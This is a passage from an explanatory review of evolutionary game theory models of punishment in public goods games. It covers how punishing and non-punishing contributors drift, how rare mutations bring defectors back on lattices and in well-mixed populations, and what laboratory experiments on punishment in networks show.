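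The punishing classes have the same weakness in a well-mixed population. At r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, a C5 contributor among its own kind earns 2.50 per game, while a rare defector earns 2.38. A C0 contributor also earns 2.50, so C5 is neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable. If drift replaces enough C5 contributors with C0 or C1, the average readiness to punish falls below about 27 percent, and a rare defector then earns more than the contributors.

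In a finite population, a strategy can also take over by chance even though selection opposes it. Some theorists therefore also require selection to make a takeover less likely than under neutral drift. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) compared this definition of evolutionary stability with the traditional one in well-mixed populations with two strategies, and found that the traditional one is sufficient if the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is large.

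The lattice simulations are probably in this range when defectors are present, since they have at least 10,000 players and payoffs strongly affect copying. But a larger population does not protect C5 from drift towards C0, because there is no selection between the two classes without defectors.

### A single defector among contributors of one class

On the lattice, a defector can spread even if it earns less than most of the population, because players compare themselves only with their neighbours. In a lattice full of C5, a contributor far from any defector earns 12.5. A lone defector receives 14 and pays 2.1 in fines, so it earns 11.90. Its four neighbours each lose 1.4 because two of their groups have one contributor fewer, and they each pay 0.21 in punishment costs. They each earn 10.89, about 1.01 less than the defector.

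The table extends this calculation to C2 and C3, and to small colonies of defectors. The figures are calculated from the payoff rules at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, using average fines and costs for each class. They do not come from published simulations.

| Class on the rest of the lattice | Lead of a single defector over a neighbour | Chance that the neighbour copies it | Average lead of two adjacent defectors | Lead of four defectors in a square |
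|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1.25 | 92% | 1.28 | −0.15 |
| C3 | 1.06 | 89% | 1.09 | −0.34 |
| C5 | 1.01 | 88% | 1.02 | −0.46 |

In all three classes, a new defector will probably gain a second site before it disappears. The defector and its neighbours are equally likely to start a comparison, so the copying chances in the table are also the chances that the defector gains a site before losing its own.

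But a colony of defectors soon runs short of contributors to exploit. Four defectors in a square earn less than the contributors next to them, even if those contributors belong to C2, so many small colonies may shrink again. Other shapes have different payoffs, so the table does not give the chance that a colony grows large.

These small differences cannot explain why C5 beats defectors and C3 loses to them. Once a colony is large, the outcome depends on which way its boundary moves. In the single-class simulations, it moves in the contributors' favour for C5 but not for C2 or C3.

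A lattice full of C5 therefore seems able to withstand new defectors, while one full of C3 or C2 would probably fall to them eventually. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not place single defectors in a lattice already filled by one class. C3 could last a long time if small colonies of defectors in its territory nearly always fail, but if mutation keeps producing defectors, one successful colony would be enough to displace it.

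This makes the cooperation between C3 and C5 less secure than it looks when the last defector disappears. If C3 then takes over through drift, everyone will cooperate, but the population probably won't be able to keep out defectors without C5.

C0 is even more vulnerable. A single defector earns 2.90 more than its C0 neighbours, and four defectors in a square still earn 0.80 more. C0's considerable share in the six-class runs at high fines therefore equals the chance that drift leaves a population unprotected against defectors.

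### Rare mutations on the lattice

The danger is different if defectors return during the drift. Helbing and colleagues tested this by adding mutations. In each update, a player switched to a random strategy with probability μ and otherwise followed the usual copying rule. The strategies were peer punishers, non-punishing cooperators, ordinary defectors and punishing defectors.

The simulations of how mutations affect drift started with 60 percent peer punishers and 40 percent non-punishing cooperators on a 1600 × 1600 lattice, with no defectors. Without mutations, the shares hardly changed during the period shown. According to the drift estimate used earlier, either strategy would need about 16 million Monte Carlo steps to take over, and the non-punishers would have a 40 percent chance of winning.

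With a mutation rate of one in a million, the punishers won quickly. Defectors appeared here and there and spread among the non-punishers, and the punishers then took over the areas where defectors had spread. The defectors' share rose temporarily just before the punishers won, then fell because few non-punishers were left to exploit. Helbing and colleagues averaged these results over 100 runs.

With a mutation rate of one in a million and 2.56 million players on the lattice, two or three players mutate in every step. Most of the later changes in strategy come from ordinary copying. A single mutant can start a colony of defectors, which can replace many non-punishers before punishers reach it.

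For r = 3.5 and a fine and cost of 0.6, a lone defector earns 2.90 more than its contributing neighbours if they do not punish, but only 0.20 more if they do. A neighbour that compares payoffs copies the defector more than 99 percent of the time among non-punishers and about 60 percent of the time among punishers. Four defectors in a square earn 0.80 more than adjacent non-punishers and 0.55 less than adjacent punishers. A small colony of defectors therefore tends to grow among non-punishers and shrink among punishers.

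Helbing and colleagues also varied the mutation rate while keeping the fine and cost both at 0.6. Peer punishers stayed dominant up to a rate of about 0.001. From about 0.01, defectors quickly took over nearly the whole population. As the rate approached 1, the defectors' share fell because copying hardly mattered and all four strategies became equally common.

Frequent mutations help defectors by breaking up clusters. A player's payoff depends on 13 players, including itself. At a mutation rate of 0.01, one of them mutates about every eight steps. At 0.001, this happens about every 77 steps, which gives the punishers more time to remove intruders. Helbing and colleagues note that a higher fine lets the punishers tolerate more mutations.

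Lee and colleagues also found that cooperation can survive continual mutation. On a lattice of 1200 × 1200 players, their mutation rate of one in a million produces about 144,000 mutations in 100,000 steps. They report the same qualitative outcome across a range of low mutation rates, so contributors could resist defectors that appeared one at a time if the fine was high enough.

In their comparison of peer and pool punishment, Szolnoki and colleagues write that introducing defectors at an arbitrarily small rate gives peer punishers an advantage over non-punishing cooperators. Their diagrams therefore show peer punishers as the winners wherever only these two strategies remain.

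That is reasonable for very large lattices, where drift takes extremely long. On a finite lattice, however, mutations can be so rare that drift finishes before defectors return. If drift leaves only non-punishers and r is 3.5 or below, there will be no punishers to stop the next defectors. A very low mutation rate can therefore be more dangerous for cooperation than a moderately low one.

Mutations that create non-punishers can also harm the punishers. In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a single non-punisher on the boundary can reverse the punishers' advance at some fines. Even where punishers beat defectors in a direct contest, they may be vulnerable to some kinds of mutation.

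### Drifting punishment in a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, the loss of defectors can create the conditions for their return. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* models a population of 1,024 players who inherit their probabilities of contributing and punishing. Each player meets four randomly assigned opponents. After each round, offspring of the more successful players replace 2 percent of the population. A mutation replaces an inherited probability with a random number between 0 and 1.

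If selection has no effect on the probability of punishing, its values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, found that the average and variance approached these figures as cooperation became almost complete. This paper, which a journal published in 2015, develops the theory in their earlier paper.

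Their theory gives the synergy factor at which contributors do better than defectors. In groups of five, it is

r = 5(1 − βq),

where q is the share of punishers and β is the fine that a defector pays if all four opponents punish. At β = 0.8, contributors need r to be above 5 − 4q. Hintze and Adami tested this by fixing the probability of punishing at five levels from 0 to 1, and the simulations matched the formula within their margin of error.

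The formula shows how drift could bring defectors back. At r = 4.5, contributors have the advantage over defectors only if more than one eighth of the population punishes. If the share of punishers drifts below that, defectors gain the advantage even though r has not changed. When defectors become common, punishing affects success again, and Hintze and Adami expect punishers to spread and drive the defectors out. They predict that populations near the critical synergy factor will alternate between cooperation and defection.

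The full cycle remains a prediction in both papers. Their simulations show that punishment drifts and that cooperation depends on how common punishment is, but they don't demonstrate the whole cycle. The mutation rule also makes part of the cycle less likely. Each mutation resets a player's readiness to punish to a value that averages one half, so frequent mutations tend to keep the population average from falling as low as one eighth. Hintze and Adami expect the cycle only if the mutation rate is low enough.

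They found that the population's history matters. When they slowly lowered r, with β = 0.8 and a punishment cost of 0.2, the population switched from cooperation to defection at about r = 4.15. When they slowly raised r again, defection persisted well above that value. If defectors return, a small increase in r may therefore not be enough to restore cooperation.

In other well-mixed simulations, reported in *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation*, non-punishing cooperators and punishers coexist through drift while defectors are rare, but defectors eventually take over the population. This coexistence lasts longer than it would without conditional punishment if the threshold in the punishment rule is low, but hardly occurs if the threshold is high.

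### Why the two settings give different results

On the lattice, non-punishers and punishers occupy separate patches, so returning defectors can replace the non-punishers and then lose those sites to nearby punishers. In a well-mixed population, defectors meet the same mix of players everywhere. If that mix has too few punishers, defectors spread at the expense of all contributors at once, and punishers have no patches of their own from which to recover.

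The outcome also depends on when defectors return. In the lattice simulations of Helbing and colleagues, mutations began while punishers still held 60 percent of the sites. Each new defector renewed selection for punishment before drift could remove the punishers. Hintze and Adami describe a population in which defectors are too rare to make punishment useful, so it has more time to decline. In their earlier paper, they attribute the loss of punishers on small lattices to neutral drift, and write that Helbing and colleagues used larger lattices to avoid this drift.

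*Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) similarly concludes that cooperation may last longer if some free-riders remain, because they maintain the difference between punishers and non-punishers. Surviving defectors select one punishing class in much the same way at r = 4.0, but here a few mutants have to do the selecting.

The kind of mutation also affects the outcome. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) describes a well-mixed population of 500 with peer punishers, antisocial punishers, non-punishing cooperators and ordinary defectors. When mutations created only the two kinds of defector, the peer punishers were stable. When mutations also created non-punishing cooperators, peer punishers became less common, until there was too little punishment to stop the defectors.

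García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied such an indirect invasion in a game that players could leave for a fixed income, as in the model of Hauert and colleagues. After defectors invaded, players who stayed out of the game replaced them, which allowed cooperation to restart. When every mutation was equally likely and selection was strong, the population spent most of its time in the punishing state.

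García and Traulsen then made non-participants less likely to switch to other strategies. The population took longer to leave non-participation, and if such switches were rare enough, it spent most of its time outside the game. The payoffs had not changed, so a result about rare mutations can depend on which strategies the mutations produce as well as on how often they occur.

### What rare defectors would do to C3 and C5

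The same reasoning applies if defectors return while C3 and C5 are still drifting. On a 100 × 100 lattice, a mutation rate of one in a million would produce one mutant about every 100 steps. If C3 started with 45 percent of the sites, the drift would last about 40,000 steps on average, long enough for around 400 mutations, many of which could create defectors.

Large colonies of defectors would take territory from C3 but lose territory to C5. Mutations would therefore probably shift the outcome towards C5, which can resist defectors on its own. C3 would lose the temporary benefit it got from C5, but the final population would be more secure.

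The strength of this shift is uncertain. In the runs of Helbing and colleagues, small colonies of defectors could grow easily among non-punishers. But C3 punishes, and four defectors in a square earn less than their C3 neighbours. Many colonies might vanish before they affected the balance between C3 and C5, so C5 would probably gain more slowly than the peer punishers did in those runs. If C3 replaced C5 by drift before a colony became large, no C5 players would be left to stop the colony.

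On this small lattice, drift would typically finish before any mutation occurred only if the mutation rate were well below one in 400 million updates. On a lattice of 400 × 400 players, the rate would have to be well below one in 130 billion. At higher rates, the outcome depends on how many mutants are defectors and how often their colonies grow large. Simulations could measure this by placing single defectors in lattices full of C3, full of C5 and divided between the two, then recording how many colonies survive and which class takes over the sites the defectors capture.

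## Other punishment rules, other networks and human experiments

In the runs where C3 survived beside C5, players formed groups of five on a square lattice and each class punished with a fixed probability. Studies that change these conditions give only indirect evidence about C3, because none uses the same classes. Experiments with people test some steps of the explanation, but not the competition between two kinds of punisher.

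### Larger groups and rewired networks

Helbing and colleagues tested larger groups, with up to 25 players, in which peer punishers competed with non-punishing cooperators. These tests do not show whether a weak punishing class would survive beside a strong one.

The cost rule also matters more in large groups. Helbing and colleagues divided both the fine and the cost by the number of other players in the group, so a punisher surrounded by defectors pays the same total whatever the group size. In Chen and colleagues' model, this punisher would pay 4α in a group of five, 8α in a group of nine and 24α in a group of 25.

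Frequent punishment is also less necessary in a large group. Four C1 contributors fine a lone defector 59 percent of the time, eight do so 83 percent of the time, and 24 almost always. Larger groups should therefore favour the milder classes, and C5 might no longer be strong enough to protect anyone. A fair test would also have to raise the synergy factor, r. In groups of nine, r would have to be 6.3 for a contributor to get back 0.70 of its contribution, as it does at r = 3.5 in groups of five.

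Helbing and colleagues also replaced almost all the links in a lattice of 400 × 400 players with random ones, keeping four neighbours for each player. At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.05, the averages over ten runs resembled the results on the ordinary lattice. This is a weak test of whether punishers can displace non-punishers, because non-punishers lose to defectors on the square lattice at this synergy factor anyway. However, Helbing and colleagues report similar results for other values.

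The competition between C3 and the defectors could turn out differently on such a network. Two random players are 200 steps apart on average on the ordinary lattice, but about 11 steps apart after the rewiring. A colony that spreads evenly through a random network has about two thirds of its players in its outermost layer, so C3 would have little protected territory in which to survive until C5 arrived.

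In real social networks, some people also have many more neighbours than others. Helbing and colleagues expected this to reduce free-riding but did not simulate it. Vukov, Pinheiro and colleagues (2013) simulated two-player games on networks that share some connection patterns with social networks, and found that the effect of punishment depended strongly on its relative cost (*Reward from Punishment Does Not Emerge at All Costs*).

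### Punishing more when others punish

In Szolnoki and Perc's 2013 model, an unconditional punisher lowers each defector's payoff by f/4 and its own by c/4 for each defector it punishes. A conditional punisher multiplies both amounts by the number of punishers in the group, including itself, and divides them by four. The table shows the results for groups that contain only defectors and one kind of punisher.

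| Punishers in a group of five | Fine per defector, unconditional | Fine per defector, conditional | Cost per punisher, unconditional | Cost per punisher, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | f | f | 0.25c | 0.25c |
| 3 | 0.75f | 0.56f | 0.50c | 0.38c |
| 2 | 0.50f | 0.25f | 0.75c | 0.38c |
| 1 | 0.25f | 0.06f | c | 0.25c |

The two kinds of punishers are equally severe against a lone defector. But when defectors outnumber the punishers, conditional punishers lose much less by punishing. The difference is largest at the exposed points of a boundary, where C5 loses the most by punishing in Chen and colleagues' model.

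The milder type therefore wins when the cost of punishment is high. Above a cost of about 0.63 at r = 3.5, or 0.56 at r = 3.8, unconditional punishers could not compete at any fine that let some defectors survive.

Szolnoki and Perc also simulated each kind of punisher without the other, at r = 3.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4. Conditional punishers became established at a lower fine, while unconditional punishers reached a larger share of the lattice at higher fines. But relative to the cost of punishment, conditional punishers achieved more cooperation unless that cost was very low.

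So a mild punisher does not always need another strategy to protect it. However, conditional punishers are mild only where severe punishment would greatly reduce their own payoff. By contrast, C3 is equally likely to punish in every group that contains a defector, and it loses an average of 2.4α when it is alone with four defectors.

### Punishing more where most players contribute

In Lee and colleagues' model, conditional punishers do the opposite, doubling both the fine they impose and the cost they bear when their group is mostly cooperative. The fixed-fine punishers are the milder kind in this model, and their position is the closest to that of C3 alongside C5.

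In the run that started from four bands, fixed-fine punishers seemed to need a more effective partner to survive. The random starts at r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 suggest the same, but only for fines between about 0.51 and 0.54. Fixed-fine punishers became more common at fines above about 0.51, but when the conditional rule was reversed, defectors stayed dominant at fines below 0.54.

The threshold was 0.46 under the original rule, about 15 percent lower than the 0.54 under the reversed rule. Lee and colleagues describe this as a reduction compared with uniform punishment. Fixed-fine punishers do most of the punishing in the reversed runs, so the reversed threshold may be close to that of uniform punishment. At r = 2.5, the original rule lost its advantage once the cost exceeded about 0.7, because both versions ended in defection.

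The survival of the fixed-fine punishers may be temporary. Lee and colleagues ran these simulations for 100,000 Monte Carlo steps on a lattice of 1200 × 1200 players. If two equally common strategies drifted neutrally there, one would need about nine million steps on average to take over. Rare mutations kept bringing defectors back but did not change the final shares over the same period, so new defectors did not quickly remove the milder punishers. However, the runs were too short to show that both kinds of punisher would last.

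### Two populations that punish each other

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides a very large population into two fixed subsets, A and B. Players from both meet at random in groups of five, but contributors punish only defectors from the other subset. Each subset's contributors therefore depend on the other subset to punish defectors in their own.

Full defection is stable in the cases they studied. Full cooperation is also stable if r is greater than both

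5[1 − 4fB(1 − a)] and 5[1 − 4fA a],

where a is A's share of the population, and fA and fB are the fines that contributors in A and B impose.

In one example, A makes up 40 percent of the population and r = 3. Each act of punishment imposes a fine of 0.4 at a cost of 0.2. If 75 percent of A and 67 percent of B contribute at the start, the population reaches full cooperation. Feng and colleagues then made punishment unequal by lowering the fine that B imposes to 0.2 and the cost that A pays to 0.05. With these values, the same start leads to full defection.

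According to Feng and colleagues' own formula, full cooperation in the example remains stable under unfair punishment as long as r is above 2.6. This contradicts their conclusion that unfair punishment inevitably leads to defection. Unfair punishment does change the starting mix that cooperation needs. If 75 percent of A contribute, the tipping point for B rises from 61 to 87 percent.

Because the mild punishers in B fine A's defectors only lightly, these defectors can displace A's contributors, leaving nobody to punish the defectors in B. C5 does not depend on C3 in this way. The support between A and B is therefore more mutual than the support between C3 and C5, but weak punishment by one side can cause both to fail.

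This model has no lattice, and players cannot move between subsets. A's punishers therefore cannot take over B's share of the population the way C5 can take over C3's.

### How much people differ in their readiness to punish

People differ in how readily they punish. Perc and colleagues review public goods experiments in which many but not all participants paid to punish others. Most of those who punished did so to people who contributed little. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

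The differences also appear in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a low offer is a costly way to punish unfairness. Perc and colleagues report that about half of responders reject offers below 30 percent, but communities vary widely. The Gusii of Kenya rejected almost all very unfair offers, while the Shuar of Ecuador almost always accepted them.

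A rejection rate of one half could mean that half of the people always punish, or that everyone punishes half of the time. This difference decided the outcome in a 2014 lattice model, where contributors who switched randomly between punishing and not punishing defeated the defectors, while a permanent mixture of punishers and non-punishers lost to them. Researchers can distinguish the two possibilities only by observing repeated decisions by the same people.

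People also adjust their punishment to the situation. They reject fewer offers as offers become more generous, and bystanders are more likely to punish selfishness when others can see them. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which people took account of how many others cooperated or punished. Szolnoki and Perc cite one in which the severity of punishment followed the majority. This behaviour resembles conditional punishment more than the fixed probabilities of C1 to C5.

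In some societies, people also punish those who contribute. Perc and colleagues report that this can stop punishment from deterring defectors, because contributing no longer protects people from being punished. In the model of Chen and colleagues, no class punishes contributors.

The snowdrift experiment of Jiang and colleagues compared mild and severe punishment, but did not test whether mild punishers could survive beside severe ones.

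### Punishment in laboratory networks

Most early punishment experiments let all members of a group observe and punish one another, as *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (2010) points out. Later experiments placed people in networks where they could affect only their neighbours.

In *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018) recruited 225 students at two Chinese universities to play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3. A player who defected gained 1 point and took 1 from the other player. Some participants could also punish, which lost them 1 point and made the other player lose 4.

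Everyone played with two others at a time. In one treatment, the partners changed at random every round. In the other two, participants kept the same two neighbours on a ring, either with or without the option to punish. The median results were as follows:

| Treatment | Cooperation | Defection | Punishment | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing partners | 4% | not stated | not available | 0.62 |
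| Fixed ring | 38% | 62% | not available | 1.52 |
| Fixed ring with punishment | 37% | 52% | 7% | 0.58 |

The fixed ring greatly increased cooperation, and cooperators on it were more likely to have cooperative neighbours. Clustering, the basis of network reciprocity, therefore also supported cooperation among people. Adding punishment brought no further benefit. It replaced some of the defection, reduced the clustering of cooperators and cancelled the gain in earnings. After the first ten rounds, cooperation slowly rose on the ring without punishment and fell on the ring with punishment.

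With four neighbours instead of two, median cooperation was only about 9 percent, whether or not participants could punish. The payoffs may explain part of this drop. Perc and colleagues report that fixed networks stabilise human cooperation only if its benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. In the game of Li and colleagues, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up 2 points per neighbour and adds 4 to each neighbour's score, a ratio of 2. This ratio is exactly at the threshold for the ring and below it for four neighbours.

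The experiment also gives a rough picture of individual differences. The median of 7 percent and the spread that Li and colleagues report imply that at least three quarters of participants punished in at most 17 percent of rounds. Even C1 punishes more often than this when its group contains defectors. But the participants had different neighbours, so some of the variation may come from how others treated them.

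The results do not refute the lattice models, because participants who punished could not cooperate in the same round, whereas C1 to C5 contribute whether or not they punish. Li and colleagues also used only one set of payoffs and had no treatment with both punishment and changing partners. A ring cannot reproduce the lattice's rough boundaries, because a block of cooperators on a ring has only two ends.

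Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the models' assumption about how defectors respond to fines. On the lattice, a fine lowers a defector's payoff, which makes the defector more likely to copy a contributor. Li and colleagues suggest that people may instead see punishment as an attempt to hurt them, and point to earlier experiments in which participants punished each other for several rounds without becoming more cooperative.

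In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found similar reactions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between players with unequal power to punish. Punishment brought no additional benefit, and it sometimes made the other player more likely to defect and retaliate. In Chen and colleagues' model, defectors never retaliate.

People may also think about punishment differently from other choices. In *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, Dewey, Ando and colleagues (2024) found that participants took longer to decide to punish than to cooperate or defect.

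### Whom people copy

All the lattice results depend on players copying neighbours who earn more. Perc and colleagues describe this as the most common assumption in models of structured populations. The human evidence shows that behaviour spreads, but not that it spreads because people compare earnings.

In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) analysed a set of laboratory experiments as a network. Cooperation spread from person to person under every punishment arrangement, but it spread further and its influence lasted more rounds when punishment cost little and had a large effect. This result is more encouraging for punishment than that of Li and colleagues, but people may have cooperated because others had cooperated with them, regardless of what those others earned.

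Bone and colleagues' experiment supports this second explanation. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns more than a cooperative partner, so a player who copied only higher earners would have no reason to switch. In games with 496 people in four rural Colombian communities, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) also found that people respond to how others behave (*Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*).

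People can also react to defectors in ways that are impossible on a fixed lattice. In experiments reviewed by Perc and colleagues, participants who could change their connections preferred to connect to cooperators, and cooperation remained stable. Some defectors began to cooperate even though their neighbours were defecting, apparently to attract new partners. Breaking connections might therefore help sustain cooperation, as punishment does in the models.

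Once the defectors have gone, nobody punishes, but players in the model still copy how readily their neighbours would punish, so the population drifts between C3 and C5. Real people could not see this readiness. If they copy only behaviour that they can observe, the drift might stop and leave a lasting mixture of frequent and occasional punishers.

None of these experiments tested whether frequent punishers can eliminate defectors soon enough to save occasional punishers. A direct test would need a public goods game on a fixed network in which people can both contribute and punish. Researchers could assign the punishing frequencies, place the two kinds of punisher in separate areas, and let participants see their neighbours' earnings before choosing whom to copy. However, Perc and colleagues warn that when an experiment recreates a model's incentives, participants can often work out which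 choice pays best. If the occasional punishers survived, this would show that the mechanism can work among people under those rules, but not that it sustains cooperation in everyday life.
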